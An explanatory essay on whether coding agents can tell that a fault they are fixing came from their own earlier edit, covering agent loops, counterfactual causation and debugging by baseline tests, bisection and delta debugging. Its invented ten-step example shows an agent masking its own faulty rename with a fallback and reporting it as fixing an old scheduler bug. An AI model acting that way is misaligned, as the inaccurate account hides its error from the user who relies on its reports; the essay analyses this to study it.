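# Can an AI agent tell that the fault it is fixing was caused by its own earlier action?

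## The question and the abilities it involves

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command or an edit, reads the result and chooses the next step. Programmers give such agents whole tasks, from fixing a bug to adding a feature. During a task, the agent often meets an anomaly, which is an unexpected result that it then sets out to fix, such as a failing test or a service that no longer starts. Some anomalies come from faults that were in the code before the agent started work. Others are self-caused, meaning they would not have occurred, or not in that form, without something the agent did earlier. Self-attribution is the agent's inference that an anomaly is self-caused, whether or not it says so.

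The inference matters because the right repair depends on the cause. An agent that traces a fault to its own edit can undo or complete that edit, while one that mistakes it for an older fault may patch the place where it appeared and leave the faulty edit unchanged.

### How a coding agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, called the harness, sends the model a prompt with instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a shell command that lists files. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. Codex sends the whole conversation each time, so the model's knowledge of its earlier steps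 comes from the prompt.

Anthropic's developer guide *How the agent loop works* gives a small example of an agent asked to fix the failing tests for one file. The agent runs the tests and finds three failures, reads the source and the test file, edits the source, then reruns the tests and reports that they pass.

The ordered record of such a run is called its trajectory. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) write it as a sequence of triples, (t₁, a₁, r₁), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ), where t is the model's stated thought, a is the action and r is the result. Their 120 trajectories, from three agents, averaged about 24 triples each. Runs can be far longer. Bolin mentions hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

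Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once. When a trajectory approaches the limit, the harness performs compaction, replacing older history with something shorter, usually a summary written by the model. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, note that agents can keep the full history in storage, but the discarded parts no longer reach the model. Working from the full history would be expensive. They estimate that summarising 800,000 tokens (word fragments) afresh for one query would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes with Claude Fable 5. In their worked example, Codex patches a type error, runs the tests and gets an output so long that it triggers compaction. The summary may keep the test failures but drop the agent's decision about the fix, so the model would receive the failures without the reasoning behind the edit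 that preceded them.

Version control provides another record, outside the context window. A system such as Git stores snapshots of a project, called commits, and can show the difference between any two or restore an earlier one. It tracks only the files someone has added to it, so a database, a running service or an installed package can change without leaving a trace there.

Tests are small programs that check whether other code behaves as intended. Evaluations of coding agents use two kinds. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains both for SWE-bench, a benchmark built from resolved bug reports and feature requests. A fail-to-pass test fails before the developers' fix and passes after it, so it checks that the repair works. A pass-to-pass test passes both before and after, so it checks that the repair hasn't broken other behaviour. *StatePortal* (2026) stresses that these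 labels depend on which two versions of the code are compared, and that researchers assign them by running the test on both. If a pass-to-pass test fails after an agent's edit, that points to a regression, which is behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it.

SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent, so the agent can cause a regression without ever seeing a sign of it. When an agent does see a failing test, that is evidence of a fault in the code, but sometimes the fault is in the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them.

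### A ten-step example

Suppose a user asks an agent to give a web service a separate time limit for opening connections. The service keeps its settings in one file, where the key `timeout` has the value 120 seconds. This invented trajectory follows:

1. The agent reads the client, the module that sends requests to other servers.
2. It runs the client's tests, and they pass.
3. It renames `timeout` to `read_timeout` in the settings file and updates the client to match.
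4. It adds a new key, `connect_timeout`.
5. It changes the client to use both limits.
6. It reruns the client's tests, and they pass.
7. It writes a test for the new limit.
8. It runs the project's full set of tests for the first time. A test of the scheduler, a module it has never opened, fails because the key `timeout` is missing.
9. It opens the scheduler and adds a fallback: where `timeout` is missing, use 30 seconds.
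10. It reruns everything, sees no failures, and reports that the new limit works and that it has also fixed a bug in the scheduler.

The scheduler now stops jobs after 30 seconds although the limit in the settings file is still 120, and no test covers the difference. Step 9 is a compensating repair, a new change that hides the effect of a faulty earlier change but leaves it in place. The agent could instead have made the scheduler read `read_timeout` or restored the key's old name.

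The slip at step 3 is an ordinary one. *SAFEdit* (2026), a study of code editing by agents, has an error category for changes that reach only part of the affected code. Its example is an agent renaming a function without updating the places that call it. Late discovery is also ordinary. In a case from *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), Codex first ran one group of tests on its own and found two failures in another package only when it later ran the full set. The code change in that case came with the task, so Codex found the failures late but had not caused them.

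At step 8 the error message fits three explanations. The agent's own rename may have removed a key that the scheduler needs. The fault may also be older. Perhaps the scheduler's test loads a separate settings file that never had the key, and the test was failing before the agent began. Step 2 covered only the client, so the agent has no earlier scheduler result for comparison. Or someone else may have caused the fault, for instance a colleague who pointed the scheduler at a different file during the session. *SWE-Touch* (2026) is a benchmark for cases like this last one, in which users edit the code an agent is working on.

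Two reruns of the scheduler's test and a look at the file changes would separate them:

| Explanation | Test on the code from before step 3 | Test on the current code with the old key name put back | File changes since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own action | Passes | Passes | All match the agent's trajectory |
| Older fault | Fails | Fails | All match the agent's trajectory |
| Another party | Passes | Fails | One edit to the scheduler that the agent never made |

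Agents sometimes compare test results with and without their own change. At step 26 of a 27-step run in *ANTE* (2026), an agent checked the tests without its change, found 13 failures, all from network errors, and concluded that they were there before its edit. The table assumes that a single change caused the failure. When two changes break a test only in combination, "cause" needs a definition.

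### Why self-attribution should be easy

A programmer who debugs a shared project has to reconstruct what other people did, and half remembers what he did himself. An agent has a log of its own actions. That makes it natural to expect agents to be good at self-attribution, and the expectation rests on five premises:

1. The action is on record where the agent can read it.
2. The agent judges its own action as strictly as it would judge another's.
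3. It can pick the responsible action out of many.
4. It can test the suspicion.
5. It acts on the result and reports it.

If all five premises hold, the agent in the example pauses at step 9, connects the missing key with its rename, confirms the connection, completes the rename and tells the user what happened. Any one of the premises can fail while the other four hold.

An agent may no longer have access to the record of its earlier actions. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) replayed a session in which an agent had settled on a design but had not yet built it. With its full history, the agent kept to the design in all 15 runs. When the harness replaced that history with its default summary, the agent kept to the design in 13 of 35 runs. This rose to 24 of 35 with a compaction method that kept all of the agent's visible prose and a short trace of every tool call,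 and let the agent look up the rest. The experiment tested whether an agent continues a plan within a single session, not whether it traces a fault, but the results make premise 1 doubtful for any run long enough to need compaction.

An agent that starts a new conversation lacks even a summary of its earlier actions. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models chains of 20 requests on the same project, each in a fresh conversation. In 1,251 failed requests the agent broke a test that protected existing behaviour, and in 1,111 of those the broken tests came from its own earlier requests. One agent, running GPT-5.6, searched the Git history before changing a feature and found that the latest commit, which was its own, had only just added it. The agent concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve and redesigned the feature, which broke two tests.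 The Git history recorded its earlier action, but nothing in the conversation connected that action with the agent. Because Cuadron and Gupta hid the tests, they measured how often agents break their own work, not whether agents recognise the breakage as theirs.

Premise 2 concerns whether the agent judges its own actions as critically as it would judge someone else's. The agent might reread step 3, take the rename for finished tidying and move on, even though it would have suspected the same rename immediately if a colleague had made it. Researchers call a model's leniency towards an action presented as its own "self-attribution bias". The name is confusing because this leniency would make the agent less likely to attribute the fault to itself.

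The agent also has to find which of its earlier steps caused the fault. *CodeTracer* (2026), a tool for diagnosing agent runs, separates steps that only inspect a project from steps that change its state. In the example, four steps before the failure changed the state (steps 3, 4, 5 and 7), and choosing among them is easy because the error message names the key. The search is harder in long logs. When three models from 2025 read the raw logs of agent runs, their F1 scores for finding the faulty steps were between 16% and 19%. F1 combines the share of flagged steps that were faulty with the share of faulty steps that the model flagged. The models were diagnosing logs they had been given, not faults they had met in their own work, so the result is relevant to premise 3 but not to premise 2.

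An agent may correctly suspect that its own action caused the fault but be unable to check. To check, it needs a way to restore the earlier state, permission to run a test there, and a test whose result does not vary by chance. Restoring the earlier state is easy if the agent renamed a key in a file under version control, but hard if it deleted a database table that had no backup.

Premise 5 covers what the agent does once it knows that it is responsible. The agent might confirm that the rename caused the fault and still add the fallback, because the fallback is the smaller edit. It might also complete the rename properly but wrongly tell the user that it fixed an old bug.

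Any of these failures can lead to the same fallback at step 9. The final code alone does not show whether the agent had lost the record, excused its own edit, searched badly, lacked a way to check, or knew the answer and ignored it, so a study that scores only that code cannot distinguish between these failures.

The premises can also partly substitute for one another. An agent with no memory of step 3 could find the rename by running the scheduler's test on each recent commit, without having suspected the rename beforehand. It would still need some sign that it had made the commit itself, which the GPT-5.6 agent lacked.

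### Abilities that resemble it

Noticing an anomaly comes before self-attribution but does not guarantee it. The agent in the example noticed the failure at step 8 and still got its origin wrong. Agents sometimes fail even to notice, and Bouzenia and Pradel have a label for misread results, such as when a test fails and the agent then thinks the bug is gone. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) scores something closer to self-attribution. Model judges read an agent's reasoning after its first mistake and record whether it ever acknowledges going wrong, and whether it did so through introspection or only in reaction to an error that the environment printed. This score applies to a mistake that has already been identified, whereas self-attribution starts from an anomaly whose origin is still unknown.

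Correcting a wrong answer is different again, because the agent is told that its own work is at fault. Cuadron and Gupta also tested this. After a failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed one attempt at repair. Five models fixed between 29% and 45% of their failures. The agents had to find the mistake, but they did not have to work out that it was theirs. A model could do well at this and still, without such feedback, blame the scheduler for a fault that its own earlier action caused.

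The last related ability is recognising one's own writing. Woolford and Suzuki cite earlier work in which some models could tell their own outputs from text that someone else had substituted for them. This skill might help an agent identify an unlabelled commit as its own work, but it would not help the agent connect that commit with a failure elsewhere. At step 9, the agent could be certain that it wrote `read_timeout` and still see no link to the scheduler.

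## When an earlier action counts as the cause

In the ten-step example, the agent's rename of `timeout` caused the scheduler's test to fail, because the test would have passed but for the rename. Lawyers call this counterfactual the but-for test. Programmers use the same idea. *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2003) defines a cause as an earlier event without which the later event would not have occurred.

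Taken literally, the definition counts far too many things as causes. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (2020) points out that even running a program is a cause of its failure. Zeller therefore looks for the closest possible world in which the failure does not occur, and counts only the smallest difference between that world and the actual one as the cause. Changing one old key name in a settings file is a much smaller difference than leaving the computer off.

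### What "without the action" means

One can undo the rename by restoring the old key name and keeping every later edit, or by returning the agent to step 3 and letting it continue from there. In the second case, the agent may rename the key at step 5 instead. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the second method, rerunning agents from a chosen step and comparing how often the outcome is bad. Shah notes that resampling an irrelevant early step also resamples the decisive later one, so the early step appears to have an effect. Rerunning the agent is informative for someone who wants to change how it behaves, but someone repairing the system needs to know what happens when the old key name is restored and nothing else changes.

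Whether an action counts as the cause also depends on what replaces it in the comparison. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, counts a step as responsible if at least one replacement for it turns failure into success. In the example, step 4 only added `connect_timeout`, and deleting it would not change the failure. But the test would have passed if the agent had used step 4 to restore the old key, so allowing that replacement makes step 4 responsible too. *CausalFlow* limits this problem by asking a model for minimally edited corrections. For most faults, it is safer to compare the action with its absence, although this does not work for omissions.

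### The Halpern-Pearl conditions

The but-for test breaks down when one fault hides another. Suppose the agent renamed the key and, in a separate edit, also broke a function called `parse`:

```python
limit = settings["timeout"]    # fails: the agent renamed this key
jobs = parse(queue_file)       # would also fail: the agent broke parse
```

The rename plainly stopped the test at the first line. But without the rename, the test would have failed at the second line, so the rename is not a but-for cause of the failure. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a well-known case with the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later.

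Describing the anomaly more exactly sometimes solves the problem. Without the rename, the test would not have failed *with a missing-key error*, which is why the definition of a self-caused anomaly includes the words "or not in that form". Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a more general solution by formally defining actual causation, in which one particular event causes another. They published versions in 2001 and 2005, and Halpern's 2015 version is simpler than both.

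The definition starts from a model M, which consists of variables and an equation for each variable that the others help determine. A context u fixes the starting circumstances. Let R = 1 if the agent renamed the key and P = 1 if it broke `parse`. Let S_R = 1 if the rename stops the test, S_P = 1 if `parse` stops it, and F = 1 if the test fails. The equations are:

- S_R = R
- S_P = P ∧ ¬S_R
- F = S_R ∨ S_P

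The notation [X ← x′] means that one forces X to the value x′ and recomputes whatever depends on it. The sign ⊨ means that a statement is true in the given model and context. Then X = x is a cause of the outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: the action and the outcome both happened. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- AC2: for some other value x′ of X, and some set W of variables frozen at the values w that they actually had, the outcome disappears. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
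- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

AC2 is the but-for test, except that other facts may be held at their actual values. In the actual run `parse` never stopped the test, so S_P = 0. Holding S_P at 0 and setting R to 0 makes F = 0, so the rename is a cause. The `parse` edit is not a cause under AC2, because the rename stops the test whatever value P has. The edit is still faulty, and the test will expose it as soon as the agent repairs the key. AC3 rules out any candidate cause with unnecessary parts. The rename plus a spelling correction in a comment is therefore not a cause, because the rename alone meets the conditions.

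The 2001 and 2005 versions also allow W to take values it never had, with an extra condition to exclude false causes. The 2001 condition was too weak to exclude dormant faults. Suppose an agent writes a faulty function behind a switch that is off, and then an unrelated edit crashes the service. The 2001 version counts the faulty function as a cause of the crash, because it allows us to imagine the switch on and the unrelated edit gone. The later versions do not count the function as a cause.

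### An edit that exposes an older bug

A user asks for a sales report that covers only paid orders, and the agent adds a filter:

```python
def mean(xs):
    """Average of xs, or 0 if xs is empty."""
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)                      # older code

def report(orders):
    return mean([o.total for o in orders
                 if o.paid])                      # the agent's edit
```

A test whose orders are all unpaid passed before the edit and now fails with a division by zero. Either removing the filter or correcting `mean` would clear the failure, so the filter and the bug in `mean` are both but-for causes. The bug is older, but it stayed hidden because `mean` never received an empty list until the filter produced one. In Zeller's account of how failures arise, a defect has no effect until some input makes the program execute it under the right conditions.

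In *How Bugs Are Born*, Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues traced the origins of 116 bugs in two open-source projects. They warn that a bug's appearance after a change doesn't prove that the change introduced it. They look for the first version that violated the requirements that applied to it at the time. By that standard, whoever wrote `mean` introduced the bug, because the function never matched its description.

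The agent should conclude both that its edit triggered the failure and that the fault to repair is in `mean`. If it recognizes only that its edit caused the failure, it may remove the filter that the user asked for and leave the bug for the next caller. An agent that recognizes only that the bug is older than its edit may dismiss the failure as unrelated and hand over a report that crashes.

Some faults are not introduced by any edit to the project. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues describe a case in which a download feature in the search engine ElasticSearch stopped working because GitHub changed its API, about seven months after the developers wrote the relevant lines. Undoing recent edits would not have fixed it.

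### Two edits that combine

Sometimes two edits are harmless apart and fail together:

```python
@cache                        # first edit: reuse the result on later calls
def load_prices():
    return [30, 10, 20]

def with_shipping():
    prices = load_prices()
    prices.append(5)          # second edit: was "return prices + [5]"
    return prices
```

The first call returns the right list, but the second returns a list with the shipping charge in it twice, because `append` changed the cached copy. The failure needs both edits, since each call would get a fresh list without the cache, and the cached list would stay intact without the `append`. Each edit is therefore a but-for cause, whichever came last, and undoing either one clears the failure. Restoring the old return line is the better repair because it keeps the benefit of the cache. The agent's `append` is still a cause if a colleague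 added the cache. If the agent runs the test on each commit in order, the test will start failing at the later edit, but that doesn't show which edit is wrong.

In other cases either edit is enough by itself. Here the agent has renamed the key and also changed how the program loads its settings:

```python
settings = {"read_timeout": 120}                        # was "timeout"

def load():
    return {k.upper(): v for k, v in settings.items()}  # was "return settings"

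load()["timeout"]                                       # missing key
```

If the agent restores only the old name, `load` returns `TIMEOUT` and the lookup still fails. If it restores only the loader, the name is still wrong. By the but-for test neither edit is a cause, even though the agent's actions wholly produced the failure. Under Halpern's 2015 definition the two edits together are the cause and each is part of it. Under the earlier versions each edit is a cause. All three versions implicate both edits, and the repair has to deal with both. An agent checking whether its rename caused the failure can easily put the old name back, see the same error and wrongly conclude that something else broke the scheduler.

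Shah divides the credit between such edits using the Shapley value. This method adds the edits in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the outcome. For the cache and the `append`, whichever edit comes second produces the failure, so each gets 1/2. In a simulated run with this structure and a total effect of 0.91, Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. The rename and the loader would also get 1/2 each, because whichever edit comes first produces the failure. The shares are equal in both cases, although undoing either edit fixes the first failure and fixing the second requires undoing both.

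Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a measure that does separate them. An action's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that action alone. When a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters must switch before a given voter's vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. The cache and the `append` each have degree 1, while the rename and the loader each have degree 1/2. A value below 1 means that undoing that edit alone will not fix the fault.

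### Work left undone

An agent can also cause a later failure by doing too little:

```python
# Task 1: let every export function accept a currency.
def to_csv(order, currency): ...    # done
def to_pdf(order): ...              # overlooked

# Task 2: produce PDF invoices in euros.
to_pdf(order, "EUR")                # fails: unexpected argument
```

If the agent had never worked on the first task, `to_pdf` would still lack the argument and the failure would still occur. The failure disappears only if we suppose that the agent had completed the work. AC2 permits that comparison because it requires only some alternative value of X. But AC2 also seems to count every colleague who could have changed `to_pdf` and did not as a cause. To fix this, Halpern ranks situations by how normal they are and disregards comparisons with any that are less normal than the actual one. For a coding agent, the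 task description can supply the standard for what is normal, since the user asked only the agent to change every export function.

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) make this kind of comparison in *ChainSWE*. They give agents several related bugs to fix in sequence in the same project. When an agent fails to fix a later bug, they test whether it succeeds with the developers' fixes in place of all its earlier ones. If it does, they call the failure a chain error. In one chain from the medical-imaging library MONAI, the developers' earlier fix covered five files, but the agent changed only the two mentioned in the bug report. A later test then failed even though the agent's next edit was correct. Excess edits can also cause chain errors. In a chain from the hardware-design library amaranth, an agent rewrote three files unrelated to its task. The next bug involved two of those files, and all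 eight of its tests failed. Where Jin and colleagues could trace a chain error to a single file, omissions outnumbered excess edits by about nine to one.

The two faults need different repairs, since excess edits should be removed and an incomplete fix should be completed. Comparing the agent's code with the developers' is also a stricter test than it looks, because the developers' fix may include changes that nobody asked the agent to make. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements that the earlier bug reports do not reveal. In such cases, the omission still explains the failure, but it is hardly the agent's mistake.

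### A correct edit and a wrong test

```python
def total(price, quantity):
    return price * quantity          # the agent's fix: was price * (quantity + 1)

def test_total():
    assert total(10, 2) == 30        # records the old, wrong result
```

The test would pass without the agent's edit, so the edit is a cause of the failure under every version of the definition. The edit is also correct. Zeller defines an error as a deviation from what is correct, and a cause need not be an error. Experiments can establish causes, but deciding what counts as an error requires a specification. Here the agent should keep the edit, correct the test, and tell the user about both. If it undid the edit just because the edit caused the failure, it would bring back the bug it fixed.

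The same thing happens when the requirements change. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, built sequences of three tasks from the histories of real projects. They retired the older tests of any behaviour that the developers later deliberately redefined, and checked that the developers' code passed all the remaining tests at every stage. If an earlier test fails during an agent's run, the failure must therefore come from code the agent wrote. Without those steps, they would have counted some correct edits as regressions.

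### Another copy, or a forgotten session

Sometimes the agent finds the responsible edit but cannot tell who made it:

```text
$ git log --format="%h %an: %s"
a41f9d2 coding-agent: Rename timeout to read_timeout
9c02b7e coding-agent: Add job scheduler
```

The rename may come from an earlier conversation that the agent cannot remember, or from another copy of the same model working on the project in parallel. This makes no difference to causation, because the variables in a Halpern-Pearl model stand for events, and the rename broke the scheduler whoever made it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experimental technique called a provenance swap, in which researchers present identical content as coming from the agent itself, an earlier agent, a tool or the user. Changing the label may change how the agent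 reacts to a fault, but it does not change what caused the fault.

The repair does depend on which session or copy made the change. If the rename came from a finished session, the agent can complete or undo it much as it would its own work. If it came from a parallel copy, that copy may still be writing code that relies on the new name. Restoring the old name could break that code, so the agent should coordinate with the copy first. It makes sense to count earlier sessions on the same project as the agent's own, as Cuadron and Gupta did in BOBA, and to treat a parallel copy as another party. A developer who wants to improve the model would instead group parallel copies with the agent's own sessions, since a habit that led one copy to make the rename may lead others to do the same.

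### Cause, blame and the place of repair

Blame depends on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations that the agent considered possible before it acted:

degree of blame = Σ (degree of responsibility in a situation) × (probability of that situation)

Suppose that before step 3 the agent thought there was a 20% chance that another module used the key `timeout`. If one did, the rename would be fully responsible for breaking it, and otherwise nothing would break. The agent's degree of blame is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. If the agent had searched the project for `timeout`, found that another module used it, and renamed the key anyway, its degree of blame would be 1. Chockler and Halpern give a similar example of a doctor who does not know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure.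 His degree of blame for a patient's death is 0 relative to what he knew, but high relative to what he should have known. A quick search is part of a careful rename, so the higher figure seems fairer to the agent's user. Forgetting the rename afterwards changes neither figure, because both concern the agent's knowledge before it acted.

The best place to repair a fault is a separate question from what caused it. Pan and colleagues give an example in which an agent wrote faulty code for splitting a file into lines, then reused the same logic in its next task and failed that too. When it started from the developers' code instead, it solved the next task. The earlier edit is a cause of the later failure, but by then the faulty logic was in two places and both needed repair. Zeller recommends the most general fix available, which may involve more code than the error itself. He also describes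 a case where a function in someone else's library is at fault but its maintainers refuse to change it, so the programmer has to work around the fault in his own code. A compensating repair is reasonable there, but it was not at step 9 of the ten-step example, because the agent could edit everything involved.

### Whether "the cause" is a matter of choice

These verdicts may depend on which definition of causation one prefers. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, and compares twelve formal definitions. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one.

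The same difficulty arises in studies of failed agent runs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 runs in which human annotators had named the one step that caused the failure, and judged 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of the 14, the system had made several attempts at the task, each of which could contain its own decisive error. In five, two cooperating agents had both contributed. Ma and colleagues also found that any of several changes could rescue the same failed task. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, therefore drop the requirement that correcting a step would have saved the run. They count any erroneous step that contributed to the failure and that the agent did not later correct. This definition works well for the rename and the loader, but it excludes the correct edit that broke a wrong test, because it counts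 only erroneous steps.

This evidence counts against naming *the* cause, but much less against asking whether a given edit is *a* cause. Once one has described the anomaly, chosen an alternative to the edit and decided what to keep fixed, the code determines whether the failure disappears. On the plainest cases the definitions agree as well. Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions, and that anything that is part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under the other two. The verdicts compare as follows:

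| The edit | But-for test | 2015 version | 2005 version | 2001 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing it alone clears the failure | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| It stopped the test before another fault could | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| It and another edit were each enough | Not a cause | Part of a cause | Cause | Cause |
| It is faulty, but another fault stopped the test first | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
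| It is faulty, but behind a switch that is off | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| It makes no difference under any combination of the other edits | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

An agent that undoes one edit and sees the failure disappear can therefore call that edit a cause without settling any philosophical dispute. If the failure remains, the agent has not yet shown that the edit was harmless, because the edit may still belong in the second or third row of the table.

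## How to test whether one's own change is to blame

In the ten-step example, the agent could find out whether its rename broke the scheduler by running the scheduler's test with and without the rename. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, argue that every causal claim about a failure needs such an experiment, however carefully someone has analysed the original run. Reading the code can still rule out some edits. For example, if the scheduler's test never runs the client's code, changes to that code cannot have made the test fail.

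### Running the test on the untouched version

The simplest experiment is a baseline comparison, in which the agent runs the failing test on the code as it was before the agent started. Programmers often do this with `git stash`, which sets uncommitted changes aside and restores the last commit:

```text
git stash push -u     # set the changes aside, including new files
(run the test)        # result without the changes
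git stash pop         # bring the changes back
(run the test)        # result with the changes
```

If the test passes without the agent's changes and fails with them, at least one of the changes contributes to the failure. If it fails both times with the same error, the fault is probably older than the changes.

`git stash` has several limitations, which follow from its description in Git's manual. Without the option `-u`, it leaves new files that Git does not yet track in place, so the version being tested still contains them. Files on the project's ignore list stay even with `-u`. The command also goes back only as far as the last commit. If the agent committed its rename at step 3, stashing does not undo the rename, so the test fails both times and a fault the agent caused looks like an old one. In that case the agent should check out the commit from before its session, preferably in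 a separate directory. A separate directory also protects a colleague's unfinished edits, which a plain `git stash` would set aside together with the agent's own.

The agent also needs to know what its edit changed. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that tries to replace one occurrence of a function call while the harness replaces every match. Reading a diff of the code before and after the edit helps the agent avoid testing the wrong hypothesis.

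A baseline comparison tests all the changes together. To examine one edit, the agent can remove it from the current version, or apply it alone to the original version. Removing the edit is the but-for test, which gives a misleading answer when two edits are each enough to cause the failure. Doing both experiments separates the cases:

| The edit | Test after removing only this edit | Test after applying only this edit |
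|---|---|---|
| It is enough to cause the failure, and nothing else is | Passes | Fails |
| It causes the failure only together with another edit | Passes | Passes |
| It is enough, but so is another edit | Fails | Fails |
| It probably plays no part | Fails | Passes |

The cached price list belongs in the second row, and the rename combined with the changed loader belongs in the third. The last row includes the word "probably" because more complicated combinations exist. For example, if any two of three edits are enough to break a test, each of the three gives the result in that row.

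### Searching among many edits

Programmers usually have few edits to suspect when a fault appears, because they run their code so often. *An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes* (Alaboudi and LaToza, 2021) analysed 30 hours of live-streamed work by 11 professional developers. The developers stopped to debug 89 times, and 79 of those episodes concerned defects they had just introduced while adding features. A new one came up after about eight minutes of programming. These defects took an average of 6 minutes to debug, compared with 51 for reported defects. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026), which reviews this research, adds that developers edited and ran their code an average of seven times before fixing a defect.

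The difference between 6 and 51 minutes does not measure how much it helps to know that a fault is one's own. Reported defects are those that earlier testing missed, so they are probably harder, and the developers may also have been less familiar with the code. Studies of bug trackers have a similar problem. According to the review in *The Dangers of Non-Self-Fixed Architecture Technical Debt and Its Impact on Time-to-Fix* (2026), original authors tend to fix their bugs much faster than other developers do, but they may choose the bugs they find easy. Fresh faults are not always easy to fix, either. In the live-streamed sessions, a fifth of the episodes with self-inserted defects lasted tens of minutes, and 14% ended without a fix. Alaboudi and LaToza did not record how often a developer first blamed the wrong change.

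An agent can get the same advantage by running all the tests after every edit, so that each run has only one new edit as a possible cause of failure. In the ten-step example, this would have exposed the rename at step 3. When the full set of tests takes an hour, edits accumulate between runs and the agent has to search them for the one that caused the failure.

Bisection is the standard method for finding which edit broke a test. Suppose an agent has made 64 edits, each saved as its own commit, and a test that passed before the first edit fails after the last. The agent runs the test on the version after edit 32. If it fails, the edit that broke it is among the first 32, and if it passes, the edit is among the last 32. Each run halves the number of possible edits, from 64 to 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the search needs six runs.

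The command `git bisect run` automates this. The user supplies a script that builds and tests each version, and Git reads the script's exit code, a number that every program returns when it ends. A 0 means the version is good, 125 means the script could not test it, and any other number up to 127 means it is bad. The Git manual advises keeping the test script outside the repository, because Git replaces the repository's files at every step. If the agent wrote the failing test at edit 40, earlier versions do not contain it.

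Bisection is reliable only if the test switched from passing to failing once. Suppose the agent broke the test at edit 10, repaired it at edit 40 and broke it again at edit 50. The first run, at edit 32, fails, so the search ends at edit 10, which the agent has already repaired, and misses edit 50. Git may also have to skip versions that do not build. If one of them is next to the responsible commit, Git can only narrow the cause to a group of commits.

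A second fault may also stop the test before it reaches the fault the agent is looking for, as when the missing key kept the test from reaching the broken `parse` function. The manual includes a script that applies a temporary repair for the second fault to each version before the test and removes it afterwards. By temporarily restoring the old key name, the agent could find the commit that broke `parse`.

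### Causes that need several edits

When two edits cause a failure only in combination, bisection stops at the later one and does not reveal the earlier. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, introduced delta debugging to find both. The method applies different subsets of the edits to the version that worked and tests each result. In Zeller's example there are eight changes, and the test fails only when changes 3 and 6 are both present:

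| Run | Changes applied | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 3 4 | Passes | |
| 2 | 5 6 7 8 | Passes | The failure needs changes from both halves |
| 3 | 1 2 5 6 7 8 | Passes | |
| 4 | 3 4 5 6 7 8 | Fails | The first half contributes 3, 4 or both |
| 5 | 3 5 6 7 8 | Fails | Change 3 is found |
| 6 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 | Fails | The second half contributes 5, 6 or both |
| 7 | 1 2 3 4 5 | Passes | Change 6 is found |

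After run 2, since neither half fails alone, the algorithm searches each half while keeping all of the other half in place. If one change is responsible, the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of changes, as in bisection. If all the changes are necessary for the failure, the algorithm still needs fewer than two runs per change.

Those counts hold only if every combination of changes gives a program that can be tested, which is often not the case. In the ten-step example, the client's new code from step 5 needs the key from step 4, so applying step 5 alone makes the client fail because `connect_timeout` is missing. That failure is unrelated to the scheduler. Delta debugging therefore allows a third result, "unresolved", and the agent should compare error messages before it counts a run as a failure. When many runs are unresolved, the algorithm divides the changes into smaller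 groups, which are more likely to leave a working program.

This can take a long time. Zeller began with a real problem, when a new release of the debugger GDB stopped working with his graphical front end. The two releases differed by 178,000 lines, which he divided into 8,721 changes. Most combinations of these changes did not produce a testable program. Cleve and Zeller needed 470 tests to isolate the responsible change, which took about a day at an average of 190 seconds each. Grouping changes to the same function reduced this to 97 tests. For general use, they recommend another version of the algorithm, which guarantees that removing any single remaining change makes the failure disappear. For n changes, it takes log₂ n tests at best and n² + 3n at worst. For 64 edits, that is between 6 and 4,288 tests.

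An agent's edits usually build on one another, which shortens the search. If every edit depends on all the earlier ones, most subsets are impossible and delta debugging reduces to bisection. If two edits can each break the test on their own, the algorithm returns only one of them. Zeller recommends undoing that one and searching again. For the rename and the changed loader, the second search would find whichever edit the first one missed.

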